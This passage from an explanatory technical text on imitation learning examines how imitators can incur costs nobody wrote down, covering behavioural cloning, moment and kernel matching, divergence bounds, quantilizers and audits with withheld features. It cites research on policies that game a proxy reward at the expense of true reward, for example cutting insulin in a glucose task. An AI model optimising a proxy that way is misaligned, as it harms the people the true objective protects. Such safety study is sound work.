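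Swamy and colleagues call the resulting repetition "latching". In some settings of the lever task, the cloned policy was still repeating its first choice after 2,000 pulls. In a simulated running task, the demonstrator knew the target speed, but the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Behavioural cloning did worse when it was given the last five steps of history, while DAgger, which can query the demonstrator, did not have the same problem.

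Their main theorem reflects this difference. For methods such as GAIL that match rewards along the imitator's own runs, the average shortfall per step in the long run is at most the remaining matching error. For behavioural cloning, the bound adds up the errors at all steps, so early mistakes can matter indefinitely. Both results assume that the reward class, whose functions may depend on the hidden context, contains the true reward. The vase example violates their other assumption, which is that for each function in the class, some function of the visible history eventually has nearly the same average under every policy.

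A simulator can relax that second condition. It has to set the context to generate a run, so a designer can give the discriminator the context during training even if the policy never receives it. The policy still has to infer what it can about the context from its history, but the discriminator can directly penalise pulls of the wrong lever.

### Does the demonstrator have to be optimal?

Under cost realizability, the demonstrator can perform badly, because the guarantee is only that the imitator will do about as well. Some other methods need an optimal demonstrator. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* constructs a two-action task in which the demonstrator picks the better action 90% of the time. The learner's class contains a single value function, which gives both actions the same value and still meets the paper's relaxed form of value realizability. A learner whose policy depends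 only on those values must choose each action with equal probability, so it falls short by an amount proportional to the length of the run, even if it can query the demonstrator without limit.

Optimality also affects what a designer can infer from the demonstrations. If the true cost lies in the discriminator class and the demonstrator is optimal, the demonstrator must be optimal for some visible cost. So if it looks suboptimal under every visible cost, at least one of those two assumptions is false. By Proposition 1 of Haug and colleagues, positive teaching risk always shows up in this way if the demonstrator is truly optimal and the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary. (The zero reward, for which every policy is optimal, does not count.)

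At any point on the set's smooth boundary, only one direction points straight out, and at the demonstrator's optimum it is the direction of the true weight vector w*. Every reward the learner can express has a weight vector perpendicular to the hidden directions. When teaching risk is positive, w* has a hidden component, so none of those vectors can point the same way as w*. For each reward the learner can express, some other policy therefore scores higher than the demonstrator's.

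The polytopes of finite problems violate the smoothness condition. The effect appears with two features when the learner sees only the first. Suppose w* = (0.87, 0.50), so that teaching risk is 0.5, and the demonstrator is optimal. The visible shortfall is the difference between the demonstrator's total on the first feature and the highest achievable total on that feature.

| Set of achievable feature totals | Demonstrator's visible shortfall | Largest loss under a perfect match |
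|---|---|---|
| Disc of radius 1 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Square with corners at (±1, ±1) | 0 | 1.00 |
| Diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) | 0 | 0 |

In the disc, the demonstrator gives up some of the first feature to get more of the second, and the learner can see this trade as a shortfall in the first feature. The loss is at most four times the shortfall, whatever the teaching risk, so a small shortfall leaves little room for harm. In the square, the demonstrator can have the maximum of both features. It looks perfect to the learner, but an imitator may match it on the first feature and have as little as possible of the second. The vase example is like the square, because keeping the vase intact doesn't interfere with laying the table. In the diamond, the demonstrator is the unique optimum of a visible reward, so matching it leaves no room for harm.

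### Mismatch as a warning sign

A designer could therefore check, before training, whether any visible cost explains the demonstrations. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turn this check into a method for a robot arm that learns from people. The robot assumes that a person chooses a movement x with probability proportional to

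exp(−β·C_θ(x))

where C_θ is a weighted sum of known features, with weights θ of length one. The number β measures how closely the person's choices follow that cost, from 0 for random movement to infinity for perfect optimisation. The robot estimates θ and β together. If β is low for every θ, none of the costs it can express explains what the person did, and it can stop and ask.

In the demonstration examples, a robot arm moved cups from a shelf to a table, and its features measured efficiency, distance to the table and distance from a laptop. A computer-generated movement that kept the cup as close to the table as possible produced the right weights and the highest β. A person's noisier attempt produced the right weights with a lower β. When the generated movement instead kept the cup away from the person's body, which no feature measured, the estimate spread over all weights at the lowest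 values of β. The robot could therefore detect that its features didn't explain the movement, but not which feature was missing.

Bobu and colleagues point out that a missing feature can also be mistaken for noise. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two movements whose visible costs differ by 1, and picks the lower-cost one 90% of the time. The best estimate of β is log 9, or about 2.2, whether the person slips at random in one choice out of ten or deliberately picks the higher-cost movement whenever a child is nearby. More data can separate the two explanations only if the situations vary and the robot records something that tends to accompany the child.

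The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret than an alarm. In the five-cell world, the check would rightly raise an alarm about the optimal demonstrator but miss the mediocre one, whose behaviour is optimal for a visible reward even though a matched imitator can do worse. The check detects a hidden concern only when the demonstrator sacrifices something visible for it, and many precautions require little or no such sacrifice.

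With a larger discriminator class, a good fit is even weaker evidence that the class contains the true cost. Bobu and colleagues expect the confusion with noise to grow as the set of possible costs becomes more expressive, because some cost will then fit almost any single demonstration. Their experiments used only a few features, whereas a discriminator network like GAIL's can express far more costs.

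Designers could also check the moment gap after training, though they would have to interpret it against their usual instinct. If the robot could only take the slow route, a gap of 0.2 would remain, and they could infer that the robot cannot do what the person does. The scraping robot has a gap of zero, which should look suspicious to anyone who has measured both the robot and the passage.

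## What would limit harm from costs that nobody wrote down?

Cost realizability would rule out the harm, but a designer can't confirm it without knowing the true cost. Otherwise, the designer can make the imitator match more of the demonstrator's behaviour, so that fewer costs can differ between the two, or check for harm using measurements left out of training. Each remedy requires extra data, computing time or attention from the demonstrator.

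### Classes that pin down the whole distribution

A discriminator class can detect every difference between two distributions without containing every function. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) prove in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* that two distributions with a moment gap of zero must be identical if weighted sums of functions in the class can approximate every bounded continuous function arbitrarily closely. Even a very small class can meet this condition. If the inputs stay within a bounded region, a class of single hidden units is enough, because weighted sums of hidden units are neural networks of any width. The class g(s) + h(a) from the pedestrian example fails the condition however large it is, because sums of such functions never produce a product of s and a.

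A gap of exactly zero would therefore leave no room for harm in the measured variables. Training reaches only a small gap, and that is much weaker. Suppose some combination of test functions, with absolute weights adding up to r, approximates the cost c to within ε(r) everywhere. Then for every r,

|E_im[c] − E_dem[c]| ≤ 2·ε(r) + r·gap

The first term covers the part of the cost that the combination misses, counted once for each policy, and the second is the usual guarantee for the rest. Increasing r shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. If ε(r) = 1/r, the best choice of r gives a bound of 0.28 when the gap is 0.01. Reducing the bound to 0.01 requires a gap of 0.0000125.

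When there are many variables, even a tiny gap between learner and expert on the discriminator's tests guarantees little about other costs. Zhang and colleagues derive a bound for a discriminator that tests single hidden units, covering all costs with size and slope at most 1. In d dimensions, the largest difference in any such cost is of order gap^(2/(d+3)), up to a logarithmic factor. The highway policies of Kuefler and colleagues had 51 inputs and two outputs, so d = 53 and the exponent is 1/28. Ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor, guaranteeing a difference below 0.1 would require a gap below 10⁻²⁸.

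The limit on slope also matters, because the cost of touching something can jump at the moment of contact. Suppose a demonstrator always stops the gripper 1 millimetre short of a glass, and an imitator always touches it. If distance is measured in metres, no cost with a slope of at most 1 differs by more than 0.001 between them, yet their total variation distance is 1. A cost that jumps at contact can therefore change completely while every cost within the slope limit stays nearly the same.

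### Why richer classes need more data

Testing every bounded function, including discontinuous ones, would make the gap equal to total variation distance and cover all costs with a known maximum, but a finite set of recordings cannot support this test. When states are continuous, a new run by the demonstrator almost never repeats a recorded state exactly. A function equal to 1 on the recorded states and −1 everywhere else therefore separates the demonstrator's new runs from its recordings, and only an imitator that replays the recordings would pass.

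A discriminator class that can fit random labels well will also find differences that are accidents of the sample, so Zhang and colleagues measure this danger by how well the class fits purely random labels on m samples. For single hidden units, the resulting error is about 12.6/√m at 95% confidence, so keeping it below 0.01 takes about 1.6 million independent samples. This bound covers only the gap the discriminator measures. For a bound that covers all costs with limited slope, the error shrinks like m^(−1/(d+3)), where d is the number of dimensions, and with 53 dimensions an error of 0.1 takes around 10⁵⁶ samples. Training directly on this larger class of costs gives a similar rate, so the difficulty comes from the number of costs the guarantee has to cover.

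### Kernel matching

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two points are, and it offers a rich class without a discriminator network to train. Kim and Park, in *Imitation Learning via Kernel Mean Embedding*, replace Abbeel and Ng's weighted sums of listed features with the functions that a kernel generates, limited to length one. The moment gap over that class then has a formula:

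gap² = average k(x,x′) + average k(y,y′) − 2 · average k(x,y)

where x and x′ come from the imitator's runs and y and y′ from the demonstrator's. The gap is zero when points from the two policies resemble each other as much as they resemble points from their own policy.

The kernel determines which costs the match covers. A linear kernel gives ordinary feature matching. A polynomial kernel of degree d matches moments up to order d, so with degree 2 the robot arm could still press one plate in 10,001 much too hard. With a Gaussian kernel, which decays with squared distance, the gap is zero only when the distributions are identical.

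Kim and Park tested the method on the nine control tasks from the GAIL paper. It did as well as GAIL or better, with gains of up to 41% when recordings were scarce. They attribute this partly to the formula, which gives the best test function exactly. The formula also avoids two problems with a network discriminator, which can lag behind the imitator or stop detecting faults it once detected.

Rare disasters can still go undetected. If a share p of the imitator's behaviour is disastrous and the rest is perfect, the Gaussian gap is at most 1.42p however bad the disaster is, or about 0.007 when p = 0.005. The touched glass is also hard to detect with a kernel one metre wide, because the gap is then about 0.0014. A narrower kernel would separate the two cases but would need more data to tell real differences from gaps between samples.

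### Two limits for a cost of unknown size

Total variation needs a maximum cost, which nobody knows for a harm that nobody has thought of. The demonstrator's own record can take its place. Write ratio(s,a) for ρ_im(s,a)/ρ_dem(s,a), and assume the imitator never does anything that the demonstrator never does. Subtracting the demonstrator's average cost changes nothing, because both occupancy measures sum to one, so

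E_im[c] − E_dem[c] = E_dem[ (ratio − 1) · (c − E_dem[c]) ]

An average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Therefore

E_im[c] − E_dem[c] ≤ √( χ² · Var_dem(c) ), where χ² = E_dem[(ratio − 1)²]

χ² is the chi-squared divergence, and the other factor is the variance of the cost under the demonstrator. Suppose a demonstrator drives too close to other cars 0.1% of the time, and each such step has a cost of a million. With χ² = 0.1, an imitator can drive too close at most 1.1% of the time, so its average cost is at most about 11,000, compared with the demonstrator's 1,000. The increase is large but finite, and the designer did not have to know that following distance mattered.

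The bound is useful only if the losses have finite variance. The Pareto losses in the discussion of Goodhart's law, which exceed t with probability t^(−2), have infinite variance, so the bound places no limit on the mean loss. If losses instead exceed t with probability t^(−3), the variance is 0.75, and χ² = 0.01 allows the mean loss to rise from 1.5 by at most 0.087.

A stricter condition removes the variance altogether. If the imitator is never more than κ times as likely as the demonstrator to do anything, then every non-negative cost satisfies

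E_im[c] = Σ ρ_im(s,a)·c(s,a) ≤ κ · Σ ρ_dem(s,a)·c(s,a) = κ · E_dem[c]

This bound also holds for heavy tails. With κ = 2, the mean of those t^(−2) losses can at most double, from 2 to 4. The imitator also never incurs a cost that the demonstrator never incurs. The cost must be non-negative because otherwise a gain could cancel out a loss in the demonstrator's average.

The ratio should compare whole runs rather than single steps. The imitator that tossed one coin for all 20 plates had a ratio of 1 at every step, but it put every plate at the left end 524,288 times as often as the demonstrator did. A limit of κ = 10 on the whole-run ratio also ensures that the average cost of the imitator's worst tenth of runs is no higher than that of the demonstrator's worst hundredth.

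### Quantilizers

A quantilizer uses this bound to improve on the demonstrator by a controlled amount. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents the idea, which comes from Jessica Taylor, a researcher there. Her example is an agent told to make money on the stock market, with an objective that ignores whether it causes a crash. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks what a base distribution would produce by the stated objective and picks at random from the top tenth. No option becomes more than ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times as high. If one in a million strategies from the base distribution would crash the market, at most one in 100,000 of the quantilizer's would.

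Drawing ten options from the demonstrator and keeping the best gives the same limit, since each option has at most ten chances to appear. The limit weakens with repetition, so a robot that quantilizes separately at each of 20 steps can make some runs 10²⁰ times as likely as the demonstrator would. A robot that draws ten whole plans and keeps the best stays within a factor of ten.

According to the online post *When to use quantilization*, plain imitation is best for many reward functions, but quantilization beats it when some fairly common actions do much better than average. Quantilization also needs a sound base distribution. If 1% of a trained imitator's choices are something the demonstrator never does, drawing ten actions from it and keeping the best can raise that share to almost 10%.

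### What ordinary training controls

Behavioural cloning barely penalises a small share of new behaviour, meaning actions the demonstrator never takes, so it is easy to overlook. If 1% of an otherwise perfect imitator's actions are new, the KL divergence from demonstrator to imitator is only about 0.01 nats per action, yet 63% of 100-step runs contain at least one new action.

| Quantity kept small | Unwritten costs it limits | Its value when 1% of behaviour is new |
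|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel gap | costs smooth enough for the kernel | at most 0.014 |
| Total variation distance | costs with a known maximum | 0.01 |
| KL divergence from demonstrator to imitator | costs with a known maximum | 0.01 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence | costs whose variance under the demonstrator is known | infinite |
| Largest ratio | non-negative costs, relative to the demonstrator's own | infinite |

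The infinite entries make the last two rows protective but also hard to achieve. A network usually gives every action a little probability, and no finite set of recordings can prove that the demonstrator would never take a given action.

### Chi-squared penalties in practice

Some of the protection survives approximation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied policies that start near a base policy and then maximise a proxy reward. The proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits. They prove that, if changes in reward are measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

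true change ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy change − √((1−r²)·χ²) )

If an imitator matches the proxy exactly, its proxy change is zero. At r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.1, the theorem then limits the loss of true reward to 0.24 standard deviations. Splitting the true reward into r times the proxy and an uncorrelated remainder gives a slightly tighter limit in this case, √((1−r²)·χ²), or 0.19. Without any matched proxy, the limit is 0.32. Matching known features and staying close to the demonstrator therefore work together, because a small divergence then needs to limit only the part of the cost that the features don't account for.

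The experiments used simulators in which optimising the proxy does harm. In the pandemic task, for example, the proxy omits the political damage some decisions cause, and in the glucose task it favours saving money on insulin over the patient's health. The table shows median true reward over five training runs (higher is better).

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld |
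|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Penalties on actions did little for the glucose patients because giving slightly less insulin at each step looks like a small change, but it gradually moves glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy accounts for where the patient ends up. The chi-squared penalty beat the KL penalty in all four columns, though a KL penalty on states alone did even better in the pandemic task, at −10.24.

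Two features of the study make the method look better than it would in practice. Each figure comes from the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer could not identify if some costs were unwritten. The theorem suggests a strength, but calculating it requires knowing the correlation with the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also estimate the divergence with a discriminator network, so any difference the network cannot detect goes unpenalised. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

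### Asking the demonstrator

An imitator that can consult its demonstrator can limit the ratio while it is still learning. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda studied such online imitation and gave a bound on unlikely events. In a simplified version, the learner keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, one of which is right. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any surviving candidate assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act.

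Suppose one candidate moves carefully every time and another does so 60% of the time. The learner then moves carefully with probability 0.6, asks with probability 0.4, and never moves carelessly. Each careful answer multiplies the second candidate's relative likelihood by 0.6. After ten such answers, which take 25 steps on average, that likelihood is below 1%, and the learner can drop the candidate and stop asking.

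The learner's own probability for an action never exceeds the demonstrator's, because the right candidate is on the list. If the learner asks with probability θ, the action's total probability, including the times the learner asks and the demonstrator takes it, is at most (1+θ) times the demonstrator's. Over a run these factors multiply to at most e^B, where B is the largest sum of the asking probabilities along any run. With B = 3 the factor is about 20, and with B = 10 it is about 22,000. The limit is useful for events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in control, but much less useful for moderately rare ones.

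The method needs a demonstrator who is available and answers quickly enough. A robot laying a table can wait for an answer, but a car on a motorway cannot. The limit on harm also fails if the right model is missing from the list or if the learner drops it too early, so the method still relies on a form of policy realizability.

### Movements that nobody recorded

None of these limits constrains behaviour that nobody measured. In the vase example, the discriminator receives the gripper's position but not the elbow's. The careless imitator breaks the vase even though it matches perfectly on the measured variables, with a kernel gap of zero, a chi-squared divergence of zero and a ratio of 1.

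If the record includes the elbow, any finite limit on the ratio prevents the imitator from swinging it out, because the demonstrator never does. This protects the vase even if nobody records it. The same movements in the same circumstances have the same consequences whoever makes them, so a limit on whole runs of observations and actions also limits consequences that nobody observes, as long as the record covers the actions completely and the demonstrator did not act on anything the imitator cannot detect. The second condition fails for a driver who brakes for a child the car's sensors miss. An imitator could brake just as often at random, and the ratio would still be 1.

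For a designer choosing sensors, complete records of what the robot does may therefore be worth more than a longer list of possible harms.

### Which feature should be added first?

When a teacher knows the true reward but the learner lacks features, teaching risk can guide the choice of new ones. Haug and colleagues propose a greedy algorithm. In each round, the teacher gives the learner the feature from a fixed set that lowers teaching risk the most, then lets it train again. For a machine, a new feature might mean an extra sensor.

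In the five-cell world, the learner starts with the central cell and a teaching risk of 1. Adding either end cell lowers the risk to 0.77, and adding both lowers it to 0.45. Yet matching the optimal demonstrator's visits to cell 5 alone would remove all room for harm. The only way to visit that cell as often as the demonstrator does is to move right at every opportunity, so the imitator would have to copy the demonstrator. The worst-case linear program would show this after one round, when the teaching risk would still be high at 0.77.

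Haug and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 random gridworlds with 70 teachable features each. Learners did significantly better with it than when they were taught features in random order. Choosing whichever feature led to the best performance in the next round worked slightly better, but it took far longer and required the teacher to know the learner's algorithm. In smaller grids with a few rewarding cells and a few costly obstacles, the first feature chosen was usually one of those cells.

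The algorithm needs the true reward weights to calculate the risk, so it can help only with costs that the teacher knows about and the learner doesn't. An example is damage to a nerve that the surgeon knows is there but the robot's camera does not show.

### Training against bad tails

Some harm comes from costs that the discriminator can measure at each step but that add up to a very high total in a few runs. Santara and colleagues added a penalty to GAIL's objective on CVaR, the average cost of the worst tenth of runs. CVaR fell on all five of their tasks, from −1,299 to −4,640 on Humanoid, and on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid it was lower than the demonstrator's. The samples were as small as those for plain GAIL, and they set the penalty's weight by a rough search on each task.

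Lacotte and colleagues point out that this objective compares the imitator's tail with the demonstrator's average. Their own method compares the imitator's tail with the demonstrator's tail, using the test function that shows the largest difference. The table gives the average reward in the worst 30% of runs on tasks with added noise.

| | CartPole | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 294 | 5,590 | 6,440 |
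| GAIL | 109 | 4,913 | 5,341 |
| Penalty on the imitator's tail | 163 | 5,141 | 6,012 |
| Tail compared with tail | 208 | 5,202 | 6,111 |

The confidence intervals of the two tail-aware methods overlap on Hopper and Walker, so the evidence that attending to the tail helps is stronger than the evidence that one method is better than the other. No method came close to matching the demonstrator on a fourth task, Pendulum.

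Limiting harm in the tail takes more data, because only the runs in the tail carry information about it. Lacotte and colleagues used 100 recordings, far more than the GAIL paper used. In 100 recordings, the worst 30% is 30 runs, and the worst 1% is a single run.

Comparing tails would detect the imitator that puts all 20 plates at one end, because a test function that counts plates on the left would have a heavier tail for that imitator than for the expert. It would not detect the harm to the vase, because these methods control the tails of costs that come from a discriminator, and the discriminator receives no information about the elbow.

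### Features kept out of training

The designer can audit the imitator by withholding some features from the discriminator, training on the rest, and then comparing the imitator with the expert on the withheld features. For highway driving, one withheld feature could be the change in steering from one moment to the next. The GAIL policy that twitched left and right on a straight road would have failed that test immediately.

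Testing a fixed list takes much less data than training against a rich class. With 1,000 independent runs, we can estimate the imitator's average on one feature between −1 and 1 to within 0.09 at 95% confidence. For 20 such features at once, the margin grows only to 0.12. Bounding the rate of a rare harm still takes as many runs as the 3/m rule requires.

The audit can also include variables missing from the demonstrations. A photograph of the shelf after each run would show the broken vase, and nobody would need photographs from the demonstrator's runs to know the vase should be standing.

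It is less clear what a pass implies about other harms, because designers list only harms they have thought of. The harms they miss may be harder to notice for the same reasons that they are harder to avoid. If 20 features were instead a random sample of everything that training left out, an imitator that matched on all 20 would, at 95% confidence, fail on at most 14% of the rest.

Withholding a feature from training also makes the imitator worse at matching it, which is a bad trade-off when the feature is a collision indicator. To avoid this, a designer can adapt cross-validation, a standard way of testing statistical models. The designer trains ten imitators, each without a different tenth of the features, checks how well each one matches the features it lacked, and then trains the final imitator on all the features. This takes eleven training runs instead of one, and the audit evaluates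 the training method more than the final policy.

The audit features lose their value if the designer keeps retraining until the imitator passes. Suppose a harmful imitator has a 5% chance of passing the audit by luck. If the designer trains up to 20 harmful imitators and deploys the first that passes, the chance of deploying one is 64%. Using new features for each attempt would reveal most of these lucky passes, but somebody would have to keep thinking of them.
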